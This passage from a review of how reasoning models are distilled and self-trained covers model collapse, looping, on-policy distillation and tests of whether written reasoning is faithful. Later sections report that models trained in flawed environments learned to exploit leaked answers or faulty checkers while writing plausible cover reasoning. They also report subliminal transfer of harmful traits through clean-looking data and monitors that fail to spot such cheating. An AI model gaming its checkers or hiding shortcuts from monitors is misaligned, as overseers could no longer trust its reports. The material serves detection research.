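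The case is weaker for large models. Kambhampati and colleagues support it by citing the Berkeley student models' tolerance of bad arithmetic, but the shuffling results are evidence against it, since the order of the steps would hardly matter if any consistent filler worked. The argument about "aha" is also weaker than it seems, because a single token can change everything the model writes next, and Hu, Lu and colleagues found that banning such words lowered accuracy. The warning about trust doesn't depend on these arguments, because a convincing chain can mislead a reader even if the model did use it. To test the separate question of whether a model used a particular chain to reach its answer, researchers interfere with the chain after training.

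### Comparing students with people

A student model that has learned when to think hard should write more on problems that people find harder. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* The first idiom in the title refers to someone who copied how people walked in the city of Handan and forgot how to walk normally, and the second to a student who surpasses the teacher.

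The researchers measured how closely the length of a model's chains followed the time people took on the same problems, which covered arithmetic, logic and everyday judgements about causes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, R1 scored 0.64. Six students distilled from R1 averaged 0.34, compared with 0.53 for the corresponding instruction-tuned models without that distillation. Accuracy rose with distillation from 85.7% to 90.0%, even though the students matched their effort to the difficulty less well.

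Hu, Peng and colleagues also found that students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer. They take this to mean that a student inflates its answers by a fixed factor, whatever the difficulty. That can't be right for individual problems. The researchers correlated the logarithm of a chain's length with the logarithm of human time, and

log(2.44 × length) = log 2.44 + log length

If the students had lengthened every answer by the same amount, the correlation would have stayed at 0.53, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation. It fell to 0.34, so they must have lengthened some answers much more than others, in a pattern that didn't follow human effort.

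The researchers' explanation is that supervised fine-tuning treats filler and decisive steps alike, so the student never learns which parts of a long chain helped reach the answer. R1 learned through reinforcement learning, where length helped only if the chain ended in a correct answer. This is plausible, but the students were also much smaller than R1, and the comparison has only one teacher of this kind. The researchers also ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token. Distilled students are especially likely to repeat themselves at that setting, which may account for some of the misplaced length.

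### Exact chains, reconstructions and summaries

If the connections between steps matter more than the exact words, a student should learn nearly as well from a different chain that leads to the same answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) compared students trained on R1's own chains with students trained on reconstructed ones. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on about 10,000 examples. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance examination.

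| Training text | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Reconstructed chains and answers | 74.4% | 59.2% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| R1's exact chains and answers | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Summaries taught the students little more than answers alone, and training on either made Qwen worse than it was before. Exact and reconstructed chains both beat summaries in all four columns, and each beat the other in two. The exact chains had a large advantage only in Qwen's JEEBench result. The quality of the reconstruction also mattered, since a weaker set of reconstructed chains brought Llama to only 50.2% on MATH-500.

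A summary can include every main idea of a solution but leave out the small steps between them. A student model needs training on those steps because it will have to generate each one before it can move on to the next.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov suggest that reconstructed chains sometimes did better because they tend to go straight to the answer, while R1's include dead ends that act as noise. Li and colleagues, however, had concluded that students need examples of running into dead ends and recovering. Neither team isolated the effect of dead ends by removing them from otherwise intact chains. The right number of dead ends may also depend on the student's size, since Zhang's team used students with 7 and 8 billion parameters and Li's used one with 32 billion.

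Llama's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 13.1% to 9.8% after training on R1's exact chains and to 9.9% after training on the reconstructed ones. The researchers suspect that Llama had learned a mathematical style of reasoning that didn't suit code.

The fit between teacher and student seems to matter in mathematics too. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that polished answers from a stronger model often scored higher for quality than small models' own answers but were worse for training those models. The post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) attributes a similar loss to forcing a student into an unfamiliar way of reasoning. For example, Qwen models trained on text from a Llama model stopped writing mathematics in their usual notation.

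### Why students repeat themselves

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same passage again and again. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. On AIME problems at temperature 0, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, hardly looped. Larger students looped less, and most models looped more on harder problems.

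A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B does, so the students can't have learned their looping from it. Pipis and colleagues attribute the looping to errors in what the students learned. They trained small models to find their way through simple graphs and identified two ways such errors cause loops.

Some reasoning steps are hard for a student model to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher model takes the right next step 60% of the time and restates a known fact 40% of the time. The student has learned to restate facts but can't tell which of ten possible next steps is right, so it divides the 60% among them.

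| Next move | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| The right next step | 60% | 6% |
| Nine wrong steps | Almost 0% | 6% each |
| Restating a known fact | 40% | 40% |

Restating the fact is now the student's most likely next step, so at temperature 0 it does this every time. The restatement doesn't advance the proof, so the most likely next step is still to restate the fact, and the student repeats it. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion.

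A student can also get stuck in a loop without meeting a hard step. If two moves are equally good, small errors in training may lead the student to give one a probability of 51% and the other 49%. When a similar choice comes up later in the chain, it tends to favor the same move. At temperature 0, this slight preference is enough to make the student choose that move every time, even if doing so keeps it in a loop.

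Raising the temperature breaks most loops because the student sometimes picks a less likely move, but it doesn't teach the student which step is right. In the example, if every other move leads back to the same point, the teacher needs an average of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, tries to make progress, and the student needs 1 / 0.06, or about 17. The effect is milder in real students, whose responses are longer than their teachers' at high temperatures.

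Pipis and colleagues also examined a response in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating that two letters go in alphabetical order. They cut the text off where the final loop began and had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there five times. All five of the student's continuations looped. The teacher produced only two distinct continuations across its five attempts, and neither looped. One reached the correct answer and the other missed a case. The teacher could continue without looping, but ordinary distillation would not have taught the student to do the same, because QwQ-32B would rarely have reached that point in its own responses.

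### Letting the teacher score the student's own text

In ordinary distillation, the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own. Suppose that at each token, the student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a choice the teacher would never make. The chance that a chain of 5,000 tokens contains no such choice is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Nearly every long chain will therefore put the student in a situation that its training text didn't cover.

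On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. (Researchers call training "on-policy" when the text comes from the model in training.) For each position in the student's text, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A common form of the loss is

loss = average over the student's texts y of Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

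KL( p ‖ q ) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here x is the problem, π is the student and π_T is the teacher. The first sum runs over the positions in the text, and the second over every token v that could come next. The KL divergence is zero when the student's and teacher's probability distributions are identical.

A student model that has just repeated a sentence might assign an 80% probability to repeating it again and 20% to moving on, while the teacher, given the same text, assigns 10% and 90%. If a single token decides between the two, the divergence at that position is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. Training reduces this divergence by making another repetition less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's chains would have had no loss at this position, because it wouldn't have occurred in those chains.

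The method resembles reinforcement learning in that the student trains on its own attempts, but the signal is much more detailed. An answer checker returns one number for a chain of 5,000 tokens, while the teacher scores each token. The teacher needs no answer key, and processing an attempt takes it much less time than generating one.

This is how DeepSeek merged V4's specialists into one student. A developer with several teachers can add up their losses, with a weight for each:

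total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ

The scores that trained V4's specialists therefore reach the student indirectly, through the specialists' probabilities.

The teacher's scores measure how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether the student is correct. Training therefore makes a false step more likely if the teacher is confident in it, and makes a valid route the student finds less likely if the teacher would never take it. The loss also treats differences in style and substance the same way. Writing "hmm" where the teacher would write "wait" incurs the same kind of penalty as writing a wrong digit, and its size depends only on the probabilities.

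The method also can't supply a step that the student is unable to recognise. In the earlier example with ten possible steps, it could make things worse. The loss is large whenever the student gives high probability to a move that has very low probability under the teacher, and nine of the ten steps are such moves. If the teacher gives each of the nine a probability of 0.1%, a student that still can't tell the steps apart minimises its loss at that point by restating the known fact about 95% of the time. This changes only if the teacher gives restating a much lower probability once the fact has appeared several times, or if the student becomes able to recognise the right step.

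## Training successive models on machine-written reasoning

A model trained on another model's reasoning chains can write the chains used to train the next model. DeepSeek did this within a single project, when an intermediate model wrote most of the examples used to fine-tune R1. Each model copies its predecessor imperfectly, and the next model copies those imperfections too. Whether the models improve or decline over several rounds depends largely on what outside information is added, such as human text or an answer key.

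### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist at Oxford, and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages of text, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. The ninth generation responded to a prompt about 14th-century architecture with a list of types of jackrabbits, according to Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. Shumailov's team called this model collapse.

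The main cause is sampling error, which is easiest to see with a normal distribution (a bell curve). Draw 100 numbers from one, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so each fitted curve is a little too narrow. With n numbers per round, the expected share of the original variance left after t rounds is

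(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

For 100 numbers and 50 rounds this gives 61%. A few runs in which the curve happened to widen raise the average, and a typical run keeps about 37%. The centre also shifts, typically by 0.63 of the original standard deviation. Larger samples greatly slow the process. With 10,000 numbers per round, the expected loss after 50 rounds is 0.5%.

Rare items disappear first. Science News gives the example of a model that still describes furry cats well but has lost its information about hairless ones. In reasoning, the rare item might be a way of solving a problem. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem with a diagram 5% of the time. The chance that 20 sampled chains include no diagram is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If each new model uses diagrams exactly as often as the 20 chains it was trained on, the chance that they have vanished by the second round is 52%. Diagrams become more common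 in other runs, so their average share stays at 5%, but a share that reaches zero stays there. A real language model would still draw a diagram occasionally, because it has learned from other text as well, but the less often it does so, the less likely the next sample is to include one.

### Keeping the original data

Shumailov's team found that the decline was minor when they kept some of the original data in each round. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reviews later work in which the error stayed bounded when researchers added synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it.

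The limit is easy to derive if each model only has to estimate one number, such as an average. Let v be the error variance from a single batch of data. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, every round adds a fresh error, and the variance after t rounds is tv. If each model trains on everything so far, the new batch makes up only 1/t of the data in round t, and its sampling error εₜ is diluted accordingly:

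estimateₜ = estimateₜ₋₁ + εₜ / t

The variance is then

v (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. After 50 rounds it is 1.63v, compared with 50v when each batch replaces the last. Vu and colleagues cite a claim that the same limit holds for models in general, although most of the experiments used small ones.

This result depends on training each model on all the data accumulated so far, so the fiftieth model trains on 50 batches. A developer with a fixed budget has to train on a sample of that data instead, and the sample contains less original data each round. Vu and colleagues think this is closest to what developers do, judging by what Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have published about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. Even with all the data, a variance of 1.63v is still worse than the first model's v, so keeping the original data limits the damage but doesn't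 explain how a model could improve by training on its own output.

Developers often have few original human-written examples of long reasoning chains to keep, but they usually have problems with known answers, which they can use to filter each round's chains.

### What a correctness filter can and can't do

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, tested such a loop on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In each round, Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, wrote ten solutions to every training problem. The researchers discarded the wrong solutions and fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of the correct ones, at most one per problem. They threw out the previous round's solutions before each new round, so a growing dataset can't explain the gains.

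| Training data (2,000 solutions) | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| Its own correct solutions, round 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| Round 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| Round 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| Round 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% |
| Its own solutions, unfiltered, one round | 45.1% | 71.6% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 45.5% | 83.0% |

The model did not collapse, and training on its own filtered solutions improved its single-attempt accuracy more than training on human-written ones did. Without the filter, the share of problems it could solve within 20 attempts fell below its starting level. Some of the first round's gain may come from learning the required answer format, because the test counted a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. After the first round, the model answered correctly more often but solved almost no additional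 problems within 20 attempts.

Costello and colleagues observed less variety in the outputs but consider this acceptable in mathematics and programming, where correctness matters more. The steady 83% in the last column doesn't measure variety of method, since a model that solves every problem the same way gets the same credit as one that can use several methods.

A filter for correctness removes errors, but it treats methods only according to how often they succeed. If a method has a share p of the chains and is right with probability a, and the other methods are right with probability b, its share after filtering is

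p′ = pa / ( pa + (1 − p)b )

When a and b are equal, the share doesn't change. If diagrams work half the time and other methods work 80% of the time, a 5% share for diagrams falls to 3.2% after one round and 0.5% after five, even without sampling error. If diagrams worked more often than the other methods, their share would grow. But if p is zero, p′ is zero however good the method is, because a filter can only keep chains that some model has written. To bring back a lost method, a developer needs another source, such as the original data, a different teacher or a prompt that asks for diagrams.

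Looser filters keep more variety. When Costello and colleagues kept programs that passed at least one test instead of all of them, the model solved 12 of 140 programming problems within 50 attempts, compared with 10 after strict filtering. Its single-attempt score was slightly lower than with strict filtering.

### The same loop without an answer key

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, trained OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on their own text without checking it for correctness. In each of three rounds, they had each model write a billion tokens of general text and then continued training it on that text. In some runs the model started from an empty prompt, and in others from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from its original training data.

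The average score on six standard tests fell in every setting. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on the setting, and the larger model from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. These losses are small compared with the jackrabbit example, but further training alone did not cause them. In a control run, training on a billion tokens from a real corpus raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3.

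The researchers then tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Whether they kept the most probable, middle or least probable third of the texts, the resulting model was no better than the starting model. They also measured the variety of each synthetic corpus by the average similarity of its texts, and found no consistent link with the losses. This is evidence against loss of variety as the main cause in their experiment, although an average over a whole corpus could easily miss the disappearance of a few rare facts or methods. GPT-4o compared samples and rated the original text above the synthetic text in at least 77% of cases, and did so more often with each round.

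The two studies reach opposite results mainly because their loops receive different information. An answer key adds information the model lacks about which of its attempts are right. Perplexity comes from the model's own probabilities, so it adds no information about the world. Text sampled from a model can't contain more information about the original data than the model does. Nakamura and colleagues similarly attribute reported cases of self-improvement to pipelines in which people add outside knowledge.

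The studies also differ in the kind of text, the stage of training and the tests, so they are only loosely comparable. The table above gives a cleaner comparison, in which the same model trained on the same number of its own solutions with and without the filter. Filtering with the answer key raised the score by 7.4 points on single attempts and 11.4 points over 20 attempts. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself, as described earlier, also adds no outside information, and its early gains can turn into collapse too.

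### Chemistry: one round of teaching and two of self-training

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, tracked a student model's behavior as well as its scores over several rounds of training. The model had to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from the starting molecules. A program marked a prediction correct only if it matched the product recorded in a set of reactions from US patents.

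The teacher, the open model Kimi K3, wrote explanations for 40,000 training reactions. It could see the recorded product while it wrote, so its job was to explain the answer, as in STaR's hints. The student, Qwen3-8B, trained on these explanations without seeing the product in its prompt. It then had two rounds of training on its own work:

1. The student wrote eight chains for each training reaction. The researchers kept 47,492 that ended in the recorded product and fine-tuned the student on them.
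2. The new version wrote 16 chains per reaction. For each reaction with both right and wrong attempts, the researchers paired a correct chain with the incorrect one whose product looked most like the right answer. They then trained the student to prefer the correct chain, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

| Stage of the student | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in nine attempts | Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens |
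|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | not measured | 11.9 |
| After the teacher's chains | 31.0% | 63.8% | 0.27 |
| After self-training, round 1 | 38.9% | 67.4% | 0.32 |
| After self-training, round 2 | 42.8% | 67.9% | 0.33 |

The teacher's chains made self-training possible, because a model that is right 1.2% of the time produces almost no correct chains to learn from. The two later rounds added 11.8 points on single attempts, but only 4.1 points over nine attempts. Before self-training, the student's most common answer out of nine was right 46.1% of the time, more often than a single attempt by the final version. Aneesh and colleagues therefore think self-training here mostly sharpened the student, making it more likely to give correct answers it could already reach.

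The last round's gain also depends on how the answers are scored. The final student often gave its answer without closing its reasoning section. The main scorer accepted such answers. A stricter scorer that ignored them gave 34.5% after the first self-training round and 34.9% after the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The filter removed 48% of the training reactions from the first self-training round because none of the student's eight attempts at them was right. On reactions that form a heterocycle (a ring containing at least one atom other than carbon), for example, the student got none right after training on the teacher's chains and still none after the final round. A larger student, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 42.7% on the same reactions after training on the same chains. The teacher's chains therefore contained useful information that the smaller student hadn't learned,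 and filtering that student's own attempts could not recover it.

The larger student rose from 26.3% to 79.0% overall after training on the teacher's chains, and self-training brought it only to 79.6%. It was already right on 86% of its attempts at the training reactions, which left few mistakes to learn from. It also outscored its teacher, Kimi K3, which scored 57.4% when it couldn't see the products. Many of the patent records omit the reagent that drives the reaction, and in those cases Kimi K3 usually predicted that nothing would happen. The recorded products gave the students information that the teacher lacked on the test.

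### What stayed fragile

Before training, Qwen3-8B used phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The teacher's chains used them 0.23 times, and after the first round of training on those chains, Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 0.27. Later rounds barely changed the rate, which makes sense because each one trained the model on chains in the style it had just learned. Counting phrases is a crude measure, and the researchers haven't checked it against human labels.

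Asking the student to reconsider did not bring the ability back. After the first stage, telling it to weigh alternatives more than doubled the number of such phrases but didn't improve accuracy. Telling it to think for longer didn't improve accuracy at any stage.

The researchers also told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The student abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers, compared with 3% to 6% when it was only asked to review them. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers. Accuracy was lower with this feedback than with the neutral request, by 3.7 points before self-training and 9.2 points after the final round.

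Aneesh and colleagues say that an ideal model would ignore this feedback because it contains no information about the reaction. That is a little harsh, since the student could not have known that the message was automatic, and early on most of its answers were wrong. A fairer comparison is with a fresh attempt at the same reaction. The final student would have kept 75% of its correct answers by starting again, compared with 68% after the feedback, and fixed 17% of its wrong ones, compared with 6%. It did worse when told to find its mistake than it would have done without a second look.

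### When correct chains make reasoning worse

The chemistry study can't show why the teacher's chains contained so little backtracking, because Kimi K3 could see the product and was also asked for a short explanation under fixed headings. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) separately tested the effect of seeing the answer. In self-distillation, the same model acts as the teacher, which sees the problem and extra information such as a solution, and as the student, which sees only the problem.

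The model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The researchers chose 100 mathematics problems it could solve only some of the time and varied what they showed it. They counted occurrences of ten words that often mark uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Uncertainty words per response | Per 1,000 tokens |
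|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning chain | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A full solution with its chain | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Responses were shorter and more confident when the extra information was more useful. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. Its score fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without help lowered the scores much less, to 51.0% and 90.9%. An answer checker would have accepted every response in both sets, because all of them had the right answer.

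Self-distillation also hurt performance when the student wrote the text and the teacher scored each token, as in the on-policy distillation described earlier. When the teacher's prompt included a full solution, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. Removing the chain from that solution made the drop smaller, but the model still scored lower than it had before training. Ordinary GRPO with an answer checker raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

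Kim and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of expressed uncertainty. A model that has the solution has no reason to express doubt, and the student copies its confidence without having the solution. The missing words are probably only part of the cause. In the Berkeley experiments, deleting words such as "wait" from the training chains removed about a quarter of the gain, far less than the losses here. A chain written with the solution in view also lacks the failed attempts that those words introduce, so the student gets no practice at recognizing when an approach isn't working.

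The same method worked well in chemistry, where scores rose quickly as responses became shorter. The researchers think this is because a short, direct routine works well on a narrow set of similar tasks, while mathematics tests include problems unlike those in training. The larger chemistry student's result fits this explanation, since it reached 79% with short single-pass chains. STaR's hints also helped on everyday questions, but GPT-J did not already reason at length, so it could not lose that behavior. Developers who use hints to train a model that already reasons at length should test it on unfamiliar problems before starting another round.

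### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up traits that no reader would find in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students picked up harmful tendencies in a similar way. A teacher fine-tuned to misbehave wrote reasoning chains for grade-school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only chains that were correct and looked harmless. Students trained on them still gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions.

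The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A little algebra suggests why. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting point by a small change in its parameters, Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. A step of training on the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes the student by

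Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

which can't be negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was, whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the teacher's change has no matching direction in its parameters.

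Later work suggests that the transfer is real but easy to disrupt. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different biases would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Self-training always meets the shared-base condition, and so does a recipe such as R1's, in which a descendant of the base model writes the examples used to fine-tune that base model again. Filtering for correctness doesn't stop the trait from being passed on, because the chains that transmit it are correct. The chemistry students were Qwen models with a Kimi teacher, so they probably picked up their single-pass style from the visible text rather than through this hidden transfer.

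### Few teachers, similar students

Many developers now train on reasoning chains from the same few models. Voronoi's *Open models' training data went from 82% American in 2023 to 98%* (October 2026), published on a data-graphics site, shows which models generated the text in 27 widely used open post-training datasets. American models, mostly from OpenAI, generated 82% of the 2023 data. Chinese models generated 98% of the 2025 data, after DeepSeek-R1 became the usual source of open reasoning datasets.

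The percentages are rough. They count rows, which range from a single instruction to a chain thousands of tokens long, and one or two large releases account for most of each year's total. Without the largest 2025 dataset, NVIDIA's Nemotron, the Chinese share is 88%. Counting each dataset once gives 9 of 11, or 82%. Voronoi covers only open datasets, so the figures don't describe what leading companies use privately. The teachers' country matters less for how similar the students are than the number of distinct teachers. A year of datasets from ten Chinese models would produce more varied students than a year in which everybody used R1.

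A list of a model's immediate teachers can understate how much it has in common with other models, because those teachers may also have been trained on other models' output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and described increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Some copying is unintentional, because later models may absorb machine-written text from the web. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that models write up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora.

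Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, looked for signs of shared teachers in how models use tools. Every model that cancels a flight must call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the booking first, so the researchers compared these optional choices. Across 150 simulated customer-service tasks, Kimi-K2 in its reasoning mode agreed with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of them. Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 agreed on 81.0%, and GPT-5 on 71.3%.

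This doesn't prove that Kimi-K2 trained on Claude's output, since even the least similar model agreed with Claude on 68.1% of the optional choices. The researchers tested their overall measure of tool use, which includes these choices, by distilling a model from a known teacher. By this measure, the student became more similar to its teacher and less similar to an unrelated model, whereas older measures showed it becoming more similar to both. The measure can detect distillation, but models' habits can also converge for other reasons, such as similar training tasks.

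Training on each other's output can make models more accurate as well as more alike. Suppose one developer's private data leads its model to estimate a quantity as 10, while another's leads to 14. In each round, both models retrain on an equal mix of their own original data and the two models' pooled output, which averages 12. Their estimates move to 11 and 13 and stay there, because each model's original data keeps them apart. Both models are now more accurate if the true value is 12, even though the developers shared no private data, but the first is less accurate if the true value is 10. Without the original data, both would move to 12 in the first round, leaving no disagreement to suggest that either was wrong. Vu and colleagues derive the general result for linear regression and report both effects in experiments with language models.

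Disagreement between models is useful because developers often use one model to check another. If three models each get 10% of problems wrong and their errors are independent, all three fail together on 0.1% of problems. If half of each model's errors are the same ones, learned from a common teacher, all three fail together on about 5%, or fifty times as often.

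## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A high score doesn't show that a model reached its answers through the reasoning it wrote. In the maze experiments, small models often found the right route after writing out a search of a different maze. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, and says it is far from settled whether models do this. Researchers call a chain faithful if it shows the reasoning that led to the answer.

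An evaluator can cut a trained model's chains of reasoning short, plant hints in its prompts, and alter the problems. It makes sense to run the tests in that order because each takes more work than the last. Cutting a chain reuses text the model already wrote, a hint adds one sentence to each prompt, and an altered problem needs a new answer.

### Cutting the chain short

If a model works a problem out, it shouldn't be able to answer reliably until most of the chain is in place. If it took the answer from somewhere else, it can answer almost at once. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turn this into a test called TRACE:

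1. Cut the chain at several points.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Sample several answers (five for mathematics) and average their rewards.
4. Plot the average against the share of the chain kept, and measure the area under the curve.

Suppose the averages for two models come out like this:

| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
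|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that works the problems out | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| Model that uses a shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues tried the test on known cheats by training models in environments with deliberate flaws. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer to each mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the answer checker accepted any negative number. For comparison, they used a larger Qwen model as a monitor, a model that reads the chains for signs of cheating.

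The cheating was hard to see in the text. One problem was to count the ways to arrange seven books, and the right answer was 48. The model wrote a plausible argument ending in "2! * 2! * 3! * 4 = 48", although that product is 96. Models trained with the negative-number flaw reasoned normally and put a minus sign in front of the result. TRACE detected them because they also gave negative answers when forced to answer early.

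The researchers measured detection with an F1 score, which is high only if most flagged responses really used the shortcut and most responses that used it were flagged. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE scored close to a perfect 1.0 on mathematics, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

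TRACE needs a reward for every forced answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid this by measuring how firmly the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong. They force an answer after each step and look at the probabilities for its first token:

confidence = Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. The sum is 0 if the model is certain and negative otherwise. It is −0.06 when one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, and −2.30 when ten tokens are equally likely. As in TRACE, the area under the curve shows how early the model committed to an answer.

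The researchers tested three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. The other two came from training with leaked answers or with a faulty checker. These are the F1 scores for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the chain | TRACE | Early confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: professor's hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
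| Mathematics: answer posing as the question number | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics: checker accepts multiples of 5 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code: professor's hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code: solution placed before the question | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code: checker accepts anything containing "2" | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

If half the responses were shortcuts, a detector that flagged every response would score 0.67. By that standard, having GPT-4o read the chains was of little use, and none of the methods did well on the professor's hint in code. Both truncation methods worked best in mathematics, on models that had learned during training to exploit a flaw. Measuring confidence took 0.35 seconds per mathematics question, compared with 3.82 seconds for TRACE.

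Asking the model itself was worse than guessing in several settings. When Zhang and colleagues asked models whether an answer would pass the checker, the models often expressed less confidence in their shortcut answers than in their honest ones, even though they had settled on the shortcut answers earlier.

The main objection to truncation is that a model can settle on an answer early without cheating. A capable model can solve the pens problem with no chain at all. Wang and colleagues therefore use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the threshold, and flag a response only if the trained model needed less of its chain than that. This assumes that the starting model wasn't already cheating and that honest training doesn't make a model much quicker to reach its answers. Honest models' scores stayed flat in these experiments, but the models were small and trained on a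 narrow set of tasks, so longer training could well produce false alarms.

Truncation also misses shortcuts that take as much reasoning as the task itself, and it can't be used when a model writes no reasoning. In the programming experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the checker without writing any.

A late answer doesn't prove that the model used the content of its chain, either, since extra tokens give a model more computation whatever they contain. In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model benefits slightly from filler such as "1 2 3" in place of its reasoning. Paraphrasing the chain helps to separate the effect of its content from the effect of extra computation. If the wording contained a private code, a paraphrase would destroy it and accuracy would fall. Anthropic found that paraphrasing did not hinder Mythos Preview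 on mathematics problems, so in that domain the model seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text, and filler supports only much weaker reasoning.

### Planting a hint

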